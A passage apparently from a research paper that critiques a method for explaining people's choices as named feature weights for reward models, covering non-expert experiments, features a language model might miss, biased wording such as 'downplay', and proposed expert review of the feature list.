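No experts took part in the experiments on weights to words, and the choices were about everyday matters. The features in a table of transport plans are already named, so the experimenter needs only the statements and corrections. For lesson plans or research plans, a language model would have to find the features, and it could miss those that only specialists notice.

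The evidence is weakest for written answers from AI systems, which are what reward models usually score. Wojtowicz and colleagues found 15 dimensions for these answers, including conciseness, clarity and practicality. The dimensions captured only 6% of the variation and overlapped a good deal, and nobody tested them on people's choices.

People may also take a feature's name to mean something other than what the language model scored. In the experiments, participants first answered five practice questions and were told whether their answers matched the language model's scores. This probably made their corrections more consistent, but it taught them the meaning that words such as "efficiency" had in those scores. An expert who means something else by the word would be correcting a different feature from the one they intended.

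The wording can discourage honest answers too. For dilemmas, the lowest level was "downplay", and few people would want to confirm that they downplay moral integrity. Planners might be just as unwilling to confirm that they neglect crew rest, even if their choices show it. A neutral statement about a trade-off, such as "You accepted a worse rest stop to arrive two hours earlier", would be easier to confirm.

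Experts could review the list before anyone makes a choice, and rename dimensions, delete irrelevant ones and add any the language model missed. During the session, a "none of these" button with a box for a short reason would let a planner mention the airfield.
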